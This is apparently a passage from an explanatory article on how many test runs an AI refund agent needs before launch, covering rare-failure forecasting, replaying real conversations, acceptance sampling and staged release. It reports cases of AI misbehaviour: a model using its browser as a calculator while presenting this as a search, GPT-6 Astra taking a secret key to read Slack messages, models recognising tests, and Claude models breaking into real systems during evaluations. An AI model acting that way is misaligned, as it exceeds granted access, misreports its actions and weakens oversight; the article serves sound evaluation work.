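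Broadwater claims more broadly that repeated runs reveal risks that a quick test misses. The two models scored 0.978 and 0.989 when they answered each prompt only three times, but by Broadwater's scoring rule, Gemma's results over 100 runs would give about 0.88. More runs on the same prompts should make an average more precise without moving it much, so something else probably differed between the two tests, such as the grading.

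A rare failure can do more harm than a common one. Suppose the refund agent pays out $2 too much on 1.4% of tasks and sends $4,000 to a stranger on 0.01%. At 10,000 tasks a day, it makes an average of 140 small errors, costing $280, and one large error, costing $4,000. A test of 200 independent runs would have only a 2% chance of including the large error. An overall failure rate of 1.41% could therefore be tolerable or alarming, depending on what the failures are.

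### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A small test is unlikely to include a failure that happens once in a million tasks, but it may include queries that come close to causing one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such queries to forecast what will happen at a much larger scale.

They start by measuring each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces a particular behaviour. A query that gets a safe answer on one run may still have a 0.1% chance of getting a harmful one. They then estimate Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Based on the mathematics of extreme values, they assume that for large n

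−log Q(n) = c · n⁻ᵈ

They fit the constants c and d to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the sample, then use the formula for a larger n.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁴ (0.01%), and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻³ (0.1%). A tenfold increase in queries therefore shrinks the exponent from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. The formula predicts that each further tenfold increase will shrink it by another quarter, to 2.25 and then to 1.69. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should therefore have an elicitation probability of about 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or 2%.

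To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used samples of 900 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is useful for spotting a serious risk but too rough for a 1% gate, since a forecast of 2% could mean an actual value anywhere from 0.2% to 20%. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to the whole sample, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

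Most of these experiments tested for one exact sentence of instructions, because its probability takes little compute to calculate from the model's word probabilities. An equally harmful answer in different words didn't count. A smaller experiment used full answers sampled from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would produce useful instructions in more than half of its answers.

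Many small risks can also add up. If each of 10,000 daily tasks has a 0.01% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one that day is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk as well, and their forecasts from 1,000 requests were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

The method assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same population, so it can't help with the missing 5% of tasks. It also assumes that the pattern among the ten riskiest queries continues far beyond the sample. Jones and colleagues checked this over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries, while large AI services handle billions.

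The refund company couldn't apply this method to its current results, because all 40 scenarios have an observed failure rate of zero, which leaves no pattern to extend. Five runs are also far too few to measure a probability of 0.1%. The developer would need many more runs on the scenarios most likely to go wrong.

### Replaying real conversations before release

Another approach is to take the test tasks from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. Software picks recent ChatGPT conversations at random from users who allow it, removes identifying details and cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The new model writes the next reply. An automated audit looks for new kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and a grading model counts the known kinds. After the release, OpenAI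 repeats the count on real traffic to see how well the first count predicted the second.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might have been 15 or about 7.

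Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with OpenAI's tests on challenging prompts, which are difficult conversations like those used for the safety scores in its system cards. They looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases, while the challenging prompts did so in seven, which is about what chance would produce. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the result suggests that a better score on a difficult test may be poor evidence that the behaviour will become rarer in ordinary use.

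The simulation did less well against a simpler method, which assumes that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no better on average than that method's. They were better for eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed substantially, but nobody knows before a release which kinds those will be.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as how the model's tools behaved. Changes in what users asked caused smaller errors, by a factor of at most about 2.5. This is reassuring for tests whose requests don't match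 current traffic, but only within a series of similar models with similar uses, because a new product could attract quite different requests.

Two other limits affect what a forecast can prove. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The same grading model also counts misbehaviour before and after the release, so if it always missed one kind, that kind would be absent from both counts and the forecast would still look accurate.

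OpenAI now includes such forecasts in its system cards. In the GPT-5.6 card, it predicts about 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation.

#### The run on 54,218 coding tasks

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra by replaying 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. On live systems, the unreleased model could have caused the damage the test was meant to detect, so another language model simulated the responses of most tools. A monitoring model then rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

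GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3 (0.063% of tasks), and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73 (0.135%). Neither received any at level 4. If the tasks are independent, a difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But GPT-6 Astra received more flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. In one example, an employee asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages.

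OpenAI treats the result mainly as evidence about its own internal use, because outside customers bring different tasks. The simulation was also imperfect. When a judging model had to pick the real run from a pair, it picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

The refund company could run a small version of this test by giving the agent the opening messages of past requests, along with a copy of the order database from the day of each request. The tasks would be realistic and in roughly the right proportions, and would include kinds the developer never thought of. The later messages would be harder to replay, since customers were responding to what a human employee had written. Customers may also write differently when they know they are dealing with a machine.

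### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave better or worse if it thinks it is being tested. OpenAI found signs of this awareness in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning on 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks. Apollo Research found them in 41.1% to 50.6% of samples from its own tests, depending on the reasoning setting, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

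A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Claude's instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the open internet. Anthropic then searched its records of other evaluations and found no other cases as severe.

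These incidents contributed to a change in Anthropic's assessment of alignment risk. In July, its system card for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk from an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as "very low". In September, the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 put the risk of catastrophic harm from alignment problems at "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosures about cybersecurity evaluations. In these four cases, the model had been told that nothing was real, but the systems were real. Harmful actions in a test are therefore worth taking seriously even when the model believed the test was simulated.

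## Setting the launch rule and reporting the result

The refund company's gate sets a failure rate of 1%, but not the size of the test, the confidence level or the treatment of crashed runs. The developer could therefore settle all of these after seeing the results. A plan written beforehand prevents that. For the refund agent, it might read:

1. The claim is that the agent fails on at most 1% of the refund requests that customers send as text. Photographs and phone calls are outside the claim.
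2. Failures that send money to the wrong person have their own limit of 0.1%.
3. The confidence level is 95%.
4. The test has 773 scenarios, each run once, and the agent passes with up to three failures.
5. Crashed runs follow the earlier rule, so a run counts once the agent has received the customer's message.
6. The developer measures the grader's catch rate with 50 planted failures, then runs the test once.
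7. The dashboard shows the result in full, whatever it is.
8. If the agent passes, it goes to a staged release. If it fails, the next build gets new scenarios.

Kaur also wants AI companies to publish such plans, including the failure rates they intend to detect and their decision criteria, so that nobody can redefine success later. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published guidance called *Best Practice* in 2026. The guidance also starts with the purpose of a test and a precise definition of what it measures, because these limit what anyone can conclude from the results.

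The confidence level determines how often an agent whose failure rate is just over the limit passes the test. At 95%, one such agent in 20 passes. If the test allows no failures, 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% requires 230 scenarios, 95% requires 299 and 99% requires 459.

### Different limits for different failures

Aircraft systems have to meet reliability targets that depend on the consequences of a failure. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the team behind the AI Agent Reliability Tracker, recommends a similar approach for AI. The team checked transcripts from the customer-service tasks in τ-bench and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for all the models, which an accuracy score would not have shown.

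The refund company could set three limits:

| Failure | Highest tolerable rate | Clean scenarios needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure, however minor | 1% (100 a day) | 299 |
| Refund sent to the wrong person | 0.1% (10 a day) | 2,995 |
| Large sum sent to a stranger | One a year | Nearly 11 million |

A single test of 2,995 scenarios can cover the first two limits if the company allows up to 20 failures in total and none that send money to the wrong person. At the earlier price of $21 per scenario, including one run, the test would cost $62,895. The plan above instead tests the 1% claim before launch and the 0.1% claim during the staged release. No affordable test can show that the system meets the third limit, so the company has to prevent that failure another way, such as by capping the size of refunds.

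### Releasing a bad agent or blocking a good one

A gate can release a bad agent or block a good one. Requiring 299 clean runs limits the risk of releasing a bad agent, since one with a 1% failure rate has only a 5% chance of passing. But an agent with a 0.5% failure rate, half what the company tolerates, has only a 22% chance of passing, and one with a 0.1% failure rate has a 74% chance.

Suppose a company tests 100 agents: 20 weak ones that fail on 1% of tasks and 80 good ones that fail on 0.1%. The gate releases about one of the weak agents and blocks about 21 of the good ones. The developers of those 21 will want to rerun the test, but routine reruns also let more weak agents through.

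Factories have the same problem when they inspect a sample of parts to decide whether to accept a whole batch. Their method, *acceptance sampling*, limits both errors by allowing a few defects in a larger sample. A plan consists of a sample size n and a number of allowed failures c. The chance that an agent with failure rate p passes is

P(pass) = the sum of C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ for k = 0 to c

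The company has to say which agents it wants to stop and which it wants to let through. Suppose it wants an agent with a 1% failure rate to pass at most 5% of the time, and an agent with a 0.2% failure rate to pass at least 90% of the time. For each number of allowed failures, c, the developer finds the smallest number of test runs, n, that meets the first requirement, then checks whether that plan also meets the second.

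| Scenarios | Failures allowed | Passes at 1% | Passes at 0.5% | Passes at 0.2% | Passes at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 55% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 76% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 39% | 87% | 97% |
| 773 | 3 | 5% | 46% | 93% | 99% |

The plan with 773 scenarios is the smallest that meets both requirements. Its chances of zero, one, two and three failures add up as follows:

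At a 1% failure rate: 0.04% + 0.33% + 1.29% + 3.34% = 5.00%

At a 0.2% failure rate: 21.3% + 33.0% + 25.5% + 13.1% = 92.9%

With this plan, the company would still release about one of the 20 weak agents, but would probably block at most one of the 80 good ones. The test costs $16,233, compared with $6,279 for 299 scenarios.

Three failures in 773 is an observed failure rate of 0.39%, so an agent's observed rate has to be well below 1% to support a claim that its true rate is at most 1%. A dashboard that turns green whenever the observed rate is at most 1% would allow up to seven failures, and an agent with a true rate of 1% would then pass about half the time.

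The price rises steeply as the good and bad failure rates get closer. To stop agents that fail 1% of the time but pass 90% of those that fail 0.5% of the time, the company would need about 2,550 scenarios, with up to 17 failures allowed, at a cost of about $53,500. An imperfect grader also increases the number of scenarios needed. If the grader catches 80% of failures and people clear the false alarms, the 773-scenario test would need 967 scenarios.

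### Choosing the evidence from the costs

The 5% chance of releasing a bad agent is a convention. Kaur instead derives how much evidence a company needs from the costs of the two errors.

Let q be the probability, after the test, that the agent is bad. Launching has an expected cost of q times the cost of a bad launch. Waiting has an expected cost of (1 − q) times the cost of delaying a good agent. Launching is the cheaper choice if

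q / (1 − q) ≤ cost of delay / cost of bad launch

The left-hand side is the odds that the agent is bad. These equal the odds before the test divided by the strength of the evidence, measured as a likelihood ratio. Rearranging gives

evidence needed = prior odds of a bad agent × (cost of bad launch / cost of delay)

Kaur writes the same result as τ = 1/(L · O₀), where L is the cost ratio, O₀ is the prior odds and τ is the inverse of the evidence needed.

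Suppose a bad launch would cost the refund company $50,000, an unnecessary delay would cost $5,000, and one in five of its earlier builds turned out to be bad. The prior odds that the agent is bad are 1 to 4, and a bad launch costs 10 times as much as a delay. To justify launching, the test results must therefore be at least 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 times as likely from a good agent as from a bad one. If a bad agent fails 1% of the time and a good one 0.5%, this takes 182 clean runs. A manager who considers good and bad equally likely beforehand needs a factor of 10, or 458 clean runs.

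If the agent's 200 clean runs were independent, they would give a factor of 2.7, which is enough for the company to launch under the first set of assumptions. But at a correlation of 0.5, the runs from the 40 scenarios count as only about 91 independent clean runs and give a factor of 1.6, which is not enough.

A conventional gate of 299 clean runs multiplies the odds that the agent is good by about 4.5. Under the formula, that is the right threshold for this company only if a bad launch costs 18 times as much as a delay. In the same calculation, each failure doubles the odds that the agent is bad, and it takes 138 clean runs to cancel that out.

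The method's weakness is that it considers only two failure rates, and the answer depends heavily on the pair chosen. With 0.2% as the good rate, 115 clean runs would give the factor of 2.5. The costs and prior odds are also guesses, and a team eager to launch can choose values that favor launching. The company should therefore put all these numbers in the plan, where others can dispute them.

### Showing that a new version is better

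Meeting the gate does not show that an agent is better than the previous version. Suppose the old version passed 198 of 200 independent runs and the new one passed all 200. If the two were equally reliable, then given two failures in the 400 runs, there would still be about a 25% chance that both came from the old version.

The difference between two versions has the sampling error of both. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement, with a 5% chance of a false finding, each version needs about

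n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs, where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For a reduction from 1% to 0.5%, the formula gives 3,679 runs per version, the same figure that Kaur reports. AdvBench's 520 prompts would detect that improvement only 22.6% of the time, although a clean record on them is enough to rule out a 1% failure rate.

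Showing that a new version fails less often than the old one can also take fewer runs than showing that its failure rate is within a limit. If the old version fails on 10% of tasks and the new one on 1%, about 80 runs of each are enough to show an improvement, but too few to show that the new version meets the 1% limit.

Running both versions on the same scenarios often reduces the number of scenarios needed to compare them. Suppose the old version fails 1% of tasks, and the new version fixes half of those failures and introduces no new ones. The versions then differ on 0.5% of scenarios, always in the new version's favour. Five such differences with none in the other direction would be convincing, since equally reliable versions would produce that result only 3% of the time. About 1,350 shared scenarios would have an 80% chance of containing at least five. The reduction is smaller if the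 versions fail on unrelated tasks or if failures are intermittent. The grader also has to stay the same, because a change in grading could otherwise look like a change in the agent.

### What the row should show

Here is the refund agent's green row, rewritten to include the information a launch committee needs. The details about retries and missing tasks are invented, like the rest of the example.

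| Field | Result |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 1% of text refund requests fail |
| System | Build 31, with the instructions and tools planned for launch |
| Passes and runs | 200 of 200 |
| Distinct scenarios | 40, run five times each |
| Assumed correlation | 0.5, based on failures in earlier builds |
| Upper limit on failure rate | 3.2%, or 7.2% if repeats add nothing |
| Grader catch rate | 40 of 50 planted failures, so at least 68% |
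| Upper limit allowing for the grader | 4.7%, or about 11% if repeats add nothing |
| Retries and exclusions | Three runs repeated after the database failed to start; none excluded |
| Not covered | Requests about two orders; attempted fraud; share of real tasks unknown |
| Decision | 1% claim not supported |

The 4.7% is 3.2% divided by 68%, the lowest plausible catch rate. As with the earlier combined limits, its guaranteed confidence is only 90%, and it applies only to the kinds of task in the test.

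This row shouldn't be green, but red would imply that the agent is known to be unreliable, and it hasn't failed once. Adding grey as a third colour solves this. A row could be green if the upper limit on the failure rate is at or below the gate, red if the lower limit is above it, and grey otherwise. The refund agent's row is therefore grey. Ten failures in 200 independent runs would make it red, because the lower limit would then be about 2.7%, above the 1% gate. A summary page has room for only a short version, such as "200/200 on 40 scenarios; failure rate up to 4.7%; gate 1%".

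#### Kaur's template

Kaur's reporting template has 22 fields for each category of harm. They include most of the numbers in the row above, the evidence threshold, the costs and prior odds used to set it, and the strongest claim the test supports. For a very rare harm, that claim may be only an upper limit. Kaur would have the developer report that limit instead of writing that it observed no harmful output.

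The template has no separate fields for the grader's catch rate or for retries and exclusions, but it requires a *positive control*, a run of the whole test on a model known to have the problem. The refund company could use an old build with a known fault. This would show whether the scenarios provoke a bad refund and whether the grader recognises it, whereas planted failures would test only the grader.

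Twenty-two fields are too many for a summary page, but they could go on a page behind it. Companies already have most of the numbers but seldom publish them. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials, and none with enough information about correlation.

#### Government guidance

NIST published an initial draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models, on 30 January 2026. It took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In early December, NIST's AI centre still listed no final version among its updates. The newest entry was a draft on measuring how much AI improves people's ability to carry out a task, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Comments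 on that draft are open until 22 February 2027.

The AI 800-2 draft supports several parts of the row. According to Smith (2026), *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends that evaluators write down what they are measuring and how they will use the results, report confidence intervals or standard errors, and avoid claims that go beyond the test. It also suggests reporting results for individual test items as well as averages.

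Researchers at Princeton University asked NIST to also recommend reporting how much results vary between runs of the same task and how severe the failures are. A reader could use the variation between runs to estimate the correlation that has to be assumed in the refund agent's row. The researchers proposed that claims should depend on whether a person will check the agent's work.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking automated graders against human judgements on a representative sample. That is good advice for ordinary benchmarks, but the refund agent fails so rarely that the company also needs to check graders on planted failures. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, including when a result is good enough to launch.

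*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), lists the exact configuration of the tested system among the things to report, which is why the row has its second field. A clean record for build 31 is weak evidence about build 32, and dashboards often stay up after the build they describe has been replaced. The department also advises withholding details that would help someone misuse the system. For example, the refund company might tell its own committee, but not its customers, which kinds of fraud the test left out.

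### When the company can't afford enough testing

If the company can't pay for 773 scenarios, or needs to rule out a failure too rare for any test to detect, it can reduce the harm a failure would do or collect the missing evidence under supervision.

#### Narrower permissions

A payment system that rejects any refund above $50 prevents the $4,000 mistake, however unreliable the agent is. The limit has to be in the payment software, because an agent can misread or ignore a limit in its instructions. The limit is also much easier to test than the agent, since the rule is the same for every conversation. It doesn't stop many small refunds to the same person, so the company would also need a daily limit per customer.

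The company could also restrict the agent to the kinds of task in the test and send everything else to staff. It would then need to know how often the software sends a task to the wrong place, which is a narrower question than how often the agent fails on untested tasks.

#### Human approval

If a staff member approves each refund before payment, a bad refund goes out only when both the agent and the staff member get it wrong. If the agent fails on up to 4.7% of tasks and the staff member stops four out of five bad refunds, at most 0.94% of tasks would end in an uncorrected failure, which is just inside the gate.

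The company needs to measure that four-out-of-five rate, which it can do by planting bad refunds in the queue. It should do this at the normal pace of work, because someone who has approved 200 correct refunds in a row may hardly read the next one. Approval also uses much of the labour the agent was supposed to save.

#### Evidence from earlier versions

A new version can need less testing if the previous one has a good record and there are reasons to expect similar behaviour. With the conservative Bayesian method, for example, 200 independent clean runs are enough only with 76% prior confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.1%. A year of live results might justify that confidence after a small change to the agent's instructions, but probably not after a change of the underlying model.

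Replaying past requests with the new version, as OpenAI does before its releases, would be useful in either case.

#### Staged release

A staged release starts the agent on a small number of real tasks, including kinds that nobody thought to test, and adds more as the results come in. NIST's March 2026 report *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* describes tests before release as valuable but also identifies a growing need to monitor AI systems in real use.

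The refund company could start with 300 tasks in which staff must approve every payment. If the failure rate is 4.7%, the agent will make about 14 mistakes, and staff will stop most of them. The agent could then handle 3,000 tasks without prior approval, with a $50 cap, while staff check every refund within a day.

If none of the 3,000 tasks fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%, provided that staff detect every failure and the tasks are independent. If staff detect only half of the failures, the limit is 0.2%. Customer complaints are a poor way to detect failures, because customers who receive too much may not report it. To make the tasks more independent, the company should spread them over two weeks, at about 215 a day. At full volume, 3,000 tasks would take only seven hours, and requests from a single afternoon might all concern the same faulty lamp.

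Requiring zero failures would again block many good agents. For the 1% claim, the company can allow up to 20 failures in the 3,000 tasks. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% would then pass about 92% of the time, compared with only 46% on the 773-scenario test. The company can apply the stricter 0.1% limit to refunds sent to the wrong person, allowing either none in 3,000 tasks or up to three in about 7,750. If the developer changes the agent during the test, the count starts again.

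This evidence costs less to gather than evidence from written scenarios. If each check takes two minutes, 3,000 checks take 100 hours of staff time. But some failures will reach real customers, so this approach suits mistakes that the company can find and correct. The company can recover an overpayment or send a missing refund, but it can't take back a customer's address once the agent has given it to a stranger.

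### The cost of waiting

Developers may object that this testing keeps products from people who would benefit from them. Suppose the company's staff currently get 3% of refunds wrong and the new agent would get 0.5% wrong. At 10,000 refunds a day, each day of delay causes 250 extra wrong refunds, so a company that counts the agent's mistakes but not its staff's will wait too long to launch.

But the size of the benefit depends on the agent's failure rate, which nobody knows before the test. The refund agent's record is compatible with a rate of 0.5%, but also with 4.7%, and at 4.7% a launch would add 170 failures a day.

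The objection better supports a different launch rule. If staff fail on 3% of tasks, the company could decide that the agent only has to do as well as they do. To rule out a failure rate above 3%, the agent would have to pass 99 scenarios without a failure. The developer has 40, and the other 59 would cost $1,239. The company would then be launching on a claim it can support, instead of treating 200 green runs as proof that the failure rate is at most 1%.

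For rare and severe failures, the number of scenarios required is prohibitive. Few companies would write the 92,097 from Kaur's earlier calculation, and a long delay to collect them would help nobody when a $50 cap can be installed in an afternoon instead.
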